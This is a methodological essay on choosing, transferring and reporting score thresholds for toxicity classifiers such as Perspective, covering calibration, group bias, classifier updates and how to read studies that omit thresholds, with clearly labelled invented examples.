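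For each dataset, the team chose the score categories that fitted its labels and used the highest score among them. They do not state the threshold they used to calculate the error rates. They give a cutoff of 0.5 only for a later analysis of which words caused the errors, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for the error rates too. The omission is unfortunate because they also ask providers for better guidance on thresholds.

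Accuracy can be lower than AUC even at the best threshold, so a gap between them does not by itself show that a threshold is badly placed. Hartmann and colleagues found that AUC was usually higher than accuracy and took this as a sign of badly placed thresholds. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 0.83 and its accuracy 62%. If toxic and harmless scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy at that AUC would be about 75%. A lower threshold might therefore raise accuracy by about 13 points, but not to 83%. On HateXplain the ranking itself is poor, so moving the threshold mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other.

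Error rates for single groups could be far higher than the overall rate. Google's service had a false positive rate of 39% on ToxiGen as a whole, but it flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of those 400 texts were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%.

In the audit, the team also swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, using 34 pairs such as "gay" and "straight". Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Sentences with "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than those with "straight". With a gap of that size, a sentence that scores 0.5 about straight people would score 0.74 about gay people and cross a threshold of 0.7. Terms for Latino people, however, mostly scored lower than their "white" counterparts.

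The evidence on dialect is thinner. The auditors attributed between 1% and 7% of each service's false positives to dialect, such as African American English. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service wrongly flags speakers of a dialect. Measuring that requires labeling harmless texts in the dialect and counting how many the service flags. The 2026 survey by Hartmann and colleagues cites earlier studies that found that Perspective and academic classifiers disproportionately flagged African American English.

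### One threshold or several

The cost rule gives a strong reason to use separate thresholds. Suppose labels show that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.20 in English and 0.05 in German. A site that uses 0.7 for both treats a miss as four times as bad as a false flag in English and 19 times as bad in German. Few site owners would choose that deliberately. If they recalibrate the scores for each language and apply one probability threshold, the same standard will apply to both languages, though the raw thresholds will differ.

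Setting a separate threshold for each language is usually the right approach. Software can identify the language of most texts, the differences between languages can be large, and it is easy to explain why German needs its own threshold. The main obstacle is the cost of labelling. A separate threshold based on a few dozen toxic texts can easily be less accurate than the shared one.

Setting separate thresholds for social groups is harder. A site would first have to know which group a text concerns or, worse, which group its author belongs to. A more lenient threshold for texts that mention a group would also benefit people who want to abuse that group. In the audit, identity terms raised the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, which were often already near the top of the scale. A threshold high enough to cancel the effect on harmless sentences would therefore miss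 more hate against the same group.

If a site uses one probability threshold for every group, a group with a higher rate of toxic comments will have a lower score threshold, because the same score implies a higher probability of toxicity for that group. Its members' harmless comments are then more likely to be removed because of what other members wrote. When a site deletes comments, keeping false positive rates similar across groups seems easier to defend, even though precision will then differ.

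I think the evidence favours recalibrating separately for each language and platform, but using a single threshold across social groups and publishing each group's error rates. Where those rates differ greatly, the site should send the affected texts to human reviewers or find a better classifier. Researchers who only want to measure toxicity have an easier problem, because they can use each group's error rates to correct the totals without treating anyone's comment differently.

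### When the classifier changes

Studies of Perspective's updates, though now mostly of historical interest, show how scores can shift when a service changes without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* dataset in February 2023 and compared the results with the published scores from 2020. About 10,000 prompts that had scored above 0.5 no longer did, while 232 rose above it. The researchers report a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

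The effect was larger at higher thresholds. The dataset's creators had chosen its 100,000 sentences so that a quarter fell into each quarter of the scale. The new scores for the full sentences, not just the beginnings used as prompts, were much lower:

| Threshold | Sentences at or above it, 2020 | Sentences at or above it, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75,000 | 50,743 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 24,947 |
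| 0.75 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Between 2020 and 2023, the number of sentences scoring above 0.5 halved, and the number scoring above 0.75 fell by 79%. To flag as many sentences as in 2020, a researcher in 2023 would have had to lower the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.25, or from 0.75 to 0.5.

These conversions should not be applied to other texts. The creators selected the sentences by their old scores, so the highest-scoring sentences included many that the old model had scored too high and a better model would score lower. Scores for a random sample would probably have shifted less.

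The changes in individual scores also suggest that the new model was better, not just more lenient. The score for the prompt "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for the opening of a sentence about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for several prompts with swear words hidden inside longer words rose from below 0.25 to above 0.6. No single new threshold could reproduce the old labels, because the order of the texts by score had changed.

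Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark that keeps adding new models to an existing ranking. HELM had been running for only about six months, and each model's scores dated from when it was added. After rescoring, the share of outputs above 0.5 changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved the most, moving from 35th place to 23rd as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

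Ranks make the other changes look bigger than they were. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places with its toxic share unchanged at 10.1%, and an Anthropic model dropped five when its share rose from 9.3% to 9.5%. The least toxic models hardly moved. With five outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone is at least 0.8 percentage points, so the benchmark could not have ranked many of the models reliably even with a stable classifier.

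Comparing a new method with scores copied from older papers causes a more serious problem. The paper introducing UDDIA, a detoxification method, took the scores of competing methods from a 2021 paper. Rescoring UDDIA only months after publication lowered its average of the highest score per prompt from 0.332 to 0.236. When all the methods were rescored with one version, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had at publication.

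This is compatible with Jigsaw's normalisation step, which Vidgen and colleagues understood as keeping a cutoff of 0.8 useful when the model changed. With both the old and the new model, Jigsaw could make sure that 80% of texts scoring 0.8 in its reference set were toxic, but the number of texts reaching 0.8 in another corpus could still change. If a new model stops mistaking the names of football clubs for obscenities, a corpus full of sports news will have a lower flagged rate at every threshold. Jigsaw also told users that it could not announce every update.

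Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the researcher rescores whenever new results come in. If its scores change, the older results need rescoring too. This takes little effort and is still worth doing with other services whose models change, such as OpenAI's endpoint. The control set should resemble the study's own corpus, because an update may affect sports news and political insults very differently, and it should include many texts near the threshold.

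### Moving a threshold to another classifier

Perspective's closure forces its users to make a larger change of the same kind, by switching to another classifier. A threshold of 0.7 on Perspective can't be assumed to work unchanged on Detoxify, even though the two classifiers' scores are highly correlated. On 5 million political tweets from the United States, Habibi and colleagues found that Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with the highest category score from OpenAI's endpoint.

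A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, whatever its slope. If one classifier always returned half the score of another, the two would correlate perfectly, but a threshold of 0.7 on the higher-scoring one would be equivalent to 0.35 on the other. The scales do differ in this case, with the average tweet scoring 0.19 on Perspective, 0.11 on Detoxify and 0.12 on OpenAI's endpoint.

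Even after correcting for scale, the classifiers would flag different tweets. Suppose the scores of two classifiers follow a joint bell curve and each flags its top 5% of texts. With a correlation of 0.85, each would flag only about 56% of the texts the other flags, and with 0.72, about 41%. Real toxicity scores are more lopsided than a bell curve, so these figures are rough, but classifiers whose scores correlate this well across millions of mostly harmless tweets can still disagree about many of the highest-scoring ones.

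Some of the disagreement arises because classifiers measure different things and read different amounts of text. The highest of OpenAI's category scores can come from self-harm or violence, which are not toxicity in Jigsaw's sense. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues note was missing from its documentation. A successor that reads the whole text may detect an insult that comes after that point.

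There are two practical ways to move a threshold. The quicker one is to match the flagged rate:

1. Take a sample of the corpus that already has Perspective scores, and find the share flagged at the old threshold.
2. Score the same texts with the new classifier and sort them by the new score.
3. Set the new threshold so that it flags the same share.
4. Keep that threshold for all later texts, because matching again every month would hide any change in toxicity.

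Matching needs no labels, but it carries over any error in the old flagged rate and assumes that the new classifier's mistakes are similar enough not to matter. On the example site, Perspective's threshold of 0.7 flags 4,000 comments, of which 2,000 are toxic. A better classifier matched to 4,000 flags might catch 2,600 toxic comments. Precision would rise from 50% to 65% and recall from 43% to 55%, while the flagged rate stayed the same. Moderators would benefit, but a researcher who corrected the count with the old error rates would get a wrong estimate. Classifiers matched on one corpus may also flag different shares of comments on another.

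The slower way is to label texts from the corpus and choose a new threshold, as for any other classifier. This doesn't require old scores, and it gives the new threshold a known precision and recall, provided the labels represent the corpus and the intended standard. However, it may break a long-running series. To keep the two periods comparable, a researcher can recalibrate Perspective and its successor on the same labelled texts, then report estimated prevalence instead of flagged rates for both periods. Anyone with such a series should score an overlapping sample with Perspective before it closes.

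Some guard models take their policy from the prompt, and rewording the prompt can change their scores. The prompt is therefore effectively part of the classifier's version, and a user who edits the policy should rescore a control set and check the threshold again. Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. A guard model with a good F1 can also be poorly calibrated, as the comparison of LLaDA-Guard with WildGuard showed.

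### What the Perspective archive allows

Researchers without an overlapping sample can use the archive of 5.9 million scores that Hartmann and colleagues collected between May and August 2026. About 4% of the records they sent to Perspective failed, mostly in languages it did not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive holds each record's identifier, six scores and the time of the query, but not the text.

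To use the archive, a researcher downloads the texts from the original dataset, scores them with the new classifier and matches those scores to the archived Perspective scores by identifier. The researcher can then find the new threshold that flags the same share of those texts as any given Perspective threshold. Where the dataset has human labels, the researcher can also compare true and false positive rates. The archive includes tens of thousands of German texts from hate speech datasets, so researchers could use it to estimate the error rates that the German translation study lacked, though only for hate speech, not toxicity in general.

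The archive also contains *RealToxicityPrompts*, with scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Researchers can use these to see how much the scores changed after Pozzobon and colleagues' study. They cannot use the archive to recover the score a text would have received in other years, such as 2021, because Perspective never disclosed its model versions.

The choice of dataset matters as much as the method. Many of the 77 datasets contain far more abuse than ordinary conversation, so a threshold matched on them may flag a different share of comments on a normal forum. HateDay may come closer because it was built to represent a single day on Twitter. The largest dataset, Civil Comments, has nearly 2 million records, but it comes from Jigsaw, and Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data. If that training data includes some of the same comments, Detoxify's error rates on Civil Comments will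 be lower than on new text. Some tweets in the older datasets are also no longer available, and those that remain may be milder than those that platforms removed.

Hartmann and colleagues intend the archive as a fixed reference for historical comparison and recommend human labels or calibrated open models for new work. A threshold matched on the archive is therefore best treated as a starting value. Users can check whether it needs adjusting by labelling a few hundred texts from their own corpus, mostly ones with scores near that value.

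## Reporting a threshold, and reading studies that do not report one

The archive of Perspective scores can help convert an old threshold into one for a new classifier, but only if the old study stated its threshold. Hartmann and colleagues say thresholds are "often unreported" but give no count, and no other review of toxicity research appears to give one. Hartmann and colleagues relied mostly on the 400 characters on either side of each mention of the tool, so they could easily have missed a threshold stated elsewhere in a paper. They leave the question of how much results depend on the threshold to later work.

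Someone could count how many studies report a threshold by rereading the 140 papers on Hartmann and colleagues' published list that used Perspective as a measuring instrument. Those are only part of the literature, since Nogara and colleagues found over 1,400 documents on Google Scholar that mentioned Perspective API by January 2024. Whoever does the count would also have to decide what qualifies as reporting. Some authors give the threshold only in their code, and others inherit one by using a metric such as toxicity probability, which was originally defined with a threshold of 0.5.

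### What a missing threshold costs the reader

Suppose a study reports that 4% of the posts on a forum are toxic according to Perspective, and gives no threshold. You score your own corpus to see how it compares, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Your flagged rate | Your corpus compared with the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | More than twice as toxic |
| 0.7 | 4% | Equally toxic |
| 0.9 | 1% | A quarter as toxic |

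The published 4% is compatible with all three conclusions, and collecting more posts would not help you choose between them. If the study had reported its threshold, you would know which row to use, although the comparison would still assume that Perspective makes the same mistakes on both corpora.

You also cannot correct the 4%, because you would need the true and false positive rates at the threshold the study used. Even if you labelled a thousand posts from the same forum, you wouldn't know at which threshold to measure those rates.

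### Toxicity rates in three model reports

The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), though the models it covers are now obsolete. It states that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The figures appear in both the main text and the appended safety document, but neither passage gives a threshold, a classifier or the number of continuations per prompt. OpenAI may have used Perspective with a threshold of 0.5, as the dataset's creators did, but it used its own moderation classifier for another test in the same report, so readers can only guess which classifier produced these figures.

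*DecodingTrust* (2023), an academic assessment of the same two model families, does state its rule. It counts a prompt if at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher on Perspective. With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text), the results were:

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.3% |

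GPT-4 appears nine times less toxic than GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's figures. *DecodingTrust* reports nearly equal toxicity for the two models on toxic prompts and a fourfold difference on non-toxic ones.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. The full dataset has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. If the *DecodingTrust* rates held for that mix, about 8.0% of prompts would get at least one toxic continuation from GPT-3.5, and 7.0% would from GPT-4. To match OpenAI's figures as shares of all continuations, GPT-3.5 would have to produce about 20 toxic continuations out of 25 on each of those prompts, and GPT-4 fewer than three. That is possible but unlikely. The two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the prompts, the model versions, the classifier or the threshold. Readers can't tell which from OpenAI's report.

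More recent reports also omit the threshold. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) introduces a language model for English and Hindi and concludes that its toxicity rates are lower than or comparable to those of similar models. It names the prompts and the classifier, both from the hate speech project ToxiGen, but its account of the test gives no threshold. It also names the software package that ran the test, so a reader can look for the default threshold there.

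Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested seven language models with Perspective. They report a toxicity probability for each model without giving a threshold. They describe it as an average score, but it can't be one, because an average score cannot be higher than the average of the highest scores. On toxic prompts, Gemma 7B has a toxicity probability of 98.41% but an expected maximum toxicity of only 0.84. The figure is probably the share of prompts or outputs that score above some threshold. That threshold may not be the usual 0.5, since elsewhere in the paper they use 0.7 to select outputs for close reading and 0.8 to select highly toxic ones.

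### How to read a study that gives no threshold

If a study's main text doesn't give a threshold, readers can look in the appendices, captions and supplementary files, then in the code. Searching the code for the name of the score or for ">" often finds the line that applies the threshold. The code is worth checking even when the paper gives a threshold, because the two may differ. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the paper introducing *RealToxicityPrompts* counts scores of 0.5 or more as toxic, while its code counts only scores above 0.5. If the search fails, readers can write to the authors.

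The next option is to infer the threshold from what the study released:

- If it released scores and yes-or-no labels, the threshold lies between the highest score labelled non-toxic and the lowest score labelled toxic.
- If it released scores and a flagged rate, sort the scores and count down. A rate of 4% in 10,000 texts means that about 400 were flagged. Because 4% may be rounded, the threshold lies somewhere around the 350th to 450th highest scores.
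- If it quotes examples with their scores, a flagged text that scored 0.62 shows that the threshold was no higher than 0.62.

Scores that you obtain later are much less reliable for inferring a study's threshold. Perspective's scores fell after 2020, so a reader who tried to recover the 0.5 threshold of *RealToxicityPrompts* from the 2023 scores would get about 0.25. Anyone who uses the 2026 archive to infer an older study's threshold faces the same problem.

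Even summary figures can narrow the range. Suppose a study reports both of the *RealToxicityPrompts* metrics. Let m be the expected maximum toxicity, p the toxicity probability and t the unknown threshold. A share p of the prompts have a highest score between t and 1, and the remaining prompts have one between 0 and t. The average m is therefore at least pt and at most p + (1 − p)t, which gives

(m − p) / (1 − p) ≤ t ≤ m / p

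If Zhang and colleagues calculated both metrics in the standard way, their results for different models limit what the threshold t could be. Mistral 7B Instruct on toxic prompts has m = 0.66 and p = 0.79, so t is at most about 0.83. Another Mistral model on non-toxic prompts has m = 0.33 and p = 0.06, so t is at least about 0.29. These bounds rule out 0.9 but not 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. Zhang and colleagues cite their analysis code, which is the better place to look for the threshold.

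If you can't infer a study's threshold, you can bound the comparison by applying every threshold it might plausibly have used to your own corpus's scores. The range should be wider than the usual 0.5 to 0.7, because *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit comments in several languages, uses 0.75, and others have used 0.9. For Perspective's toxicity score, 0.5 to 0.9 covers most conventional choices, but a threshold that a study tuned on its own labels could fall outside that range.

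In the invented case, your flagged rate falls from 9% to 1% over this range. The study's 4% lies in between, so you can't tell which corpus has the higher flagged rate. If the study had reported 12%, its rate would be between 1.3 and 12 times yours, depending on the threshold, so you could report that it was higher but not by how much. This comparison works only if you use the same classifier as the study, ideally in the same version.

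If you had relied on the narrower range of 0.5 to 0.7, your rate would have run only from 9% to 4%, and you would have wrongly concluded that your corpus was at least as toxic as the forum. A study that used a threshold of 0.75 could show that your corpus was less toxic.

### Which comparisons to keep

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the researchers probably applied one threshold throughout. This table suggests what to do with common claims when the threshold is missing:

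| Claim | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| 4% of posts on the forum are toxic | Don't use it as an estimate of prevalence |
| Group A has a higher flagged rate than group B in the same study | Keep the direction, provisionally |
| Group A is twice as toxic as group B in the same study | Drop the "twice" |
| The forum in one study is more toxic than the forum in another | Drop it, unless the bounds settle the order |

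If a study doesn't report its threshold, the direction of a difference between two groups is only provisional, because the order can reverse at another threshold. The direction is more secure if a measure that needs no threshold agrees with it. Zhang and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions were less toxic than their base versions. For Mistral 7B on toxic prompts, tuning lowered the toxicity probability from 99.5% to 79.3% and the expected maximum toxicity from 0.86 to 0.66. Expected maximum toxicity doesn't depend on the missing threshold, so the finding that tuning helped probably stands.

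By the same test, OpenAI's claim of a ninefold difference in toxicity between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is weaker than it looks. The comparison is within one report, and *DecodingTrust* also found that GPT-4 produced toxic text for fewer non-toxic prompts. But on toxic prompts, it found an expected maximum toxicity of 0.38 for GPT-4 and 0.37 for GPT-3.5. I would keep the claim that GPT-4 was less toxic on non-toxic prompts and drop the ninefold difference.

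Some comparisons that appear to be within a study are really between studies, because the authors copied the results for rival methods from older papers. Pozzobon and colleagues advise readers to assume that the copied scores are outdated unless someone has rescored the original outputs. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this problem by rerunning all the competing methods and scoring the new outputs, citing Perspective's changes over time.

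### What to report, and why

A study that turns scores into labels should report the following:

1. The classifier and its version, because the same threshold can set a different standard on another classifier or version. For Perspective, the query date has to stand in for a version number.
2. The attribute, such as toxicity or severe toxicity, because precision at the same threshold can differ greatly between them.
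3. The date of scoring. If the researchers scored some texts earlier than others, they should give each date. Many language model studies combine old scores for the prompts with new scores for the outputs, and Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than scoring both at the same time.
4. The threshold, and whether a score equal to it counts. Scores with many decimal places rarely land exactly on the threshold, but coarse scales are different. On AWS's six-value scale, "above 0.6" and "0.6 or above" could give very different flagged rates.
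5. How and when they chose the threshold. This tells readers which error the researchers were trying to avoid, and whether they could have picked the threshold to suit the result. Kumar and colleagues do this well in their study of Reddit accounts, and even state that they tested thresholds in steps of 0.01.
6. The true and false positive rates on labelled texts, with the number of toxic and harmless texts behind each rate. Readers can use them to correct the flagged rate, group by group if necessary, and to work out how uncertain the correction is.
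7. A threshold sweep. Readers who use another threshold can then find the matching figure. Even flagged rates at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would have solved the problem in the invented case.
8. The raw scores, with an identifier for each text. They let readers apply any threshold, even after a classifier has closed. Publishing identifiers instead of texts, as Hartmann and colleagues did, avoids spreading abuse or personal data.

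Studies of language models should also report the system prompt, the number of outputs per prompt, and whether they counted toxic outputs or prompts with at least one toxic output. In *DecodingTrust*, a system prompt designed to provoke toxicity raised GPT-4's toxicity rate on non-toxic prompts from 0.3% to 100%, far more than any reasonable choice of threshold would.

Stating a threshold takes very little space. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which describes a method for making language models less toxic, states in one sentence that outputs scoring above 50% on Perspective count as toxic, and in another defines its toxic ratio as the share of all responses that exceed that threshold. Aleksandric and colleagues count a reply as toxic if its score is "equal to or higher than 0.6". *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, names the attribute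 and gives the rule as a score of at least 0.5.

### A model methods paragraph

This example covers most of the list in under 200 words. The study and its figures are invented.

> We scored 100,000 comments from two forums on 3 November 2026, using the toxicity score of Classifier X, version 2.1. We counted a comment as toxic if it scored 0.62 or higher. We chose this threshold before comparing the forums. It was the lowest with a precision of at least 70% on 1,000 labelled comments. To test it, we drew 3,000 other comments at random. Three people labelled each one using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, without seeing its score, and we used the majority label. They judged 144 comments (4.8%) to be toxic. The threshold flagged 86 of these (60%) and 34 of the 2,856 others (1.2%). The false positive rate was 1.1% in forum A and 1.3% in forum B. The threshold flagged 4.0% of the full corpus.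 Forum A had a higher share of comments flagged than forum B at every threshold from 0.30 to 0.95, as the appendix shows. We have published the comment identifiers, raw scores, labels and code.

Researchers without labels can replace the sentences about testing with a warning: "We did not check these scores against human judgements, so our flagged rates are not estimates of how much of the corpus is toxic."
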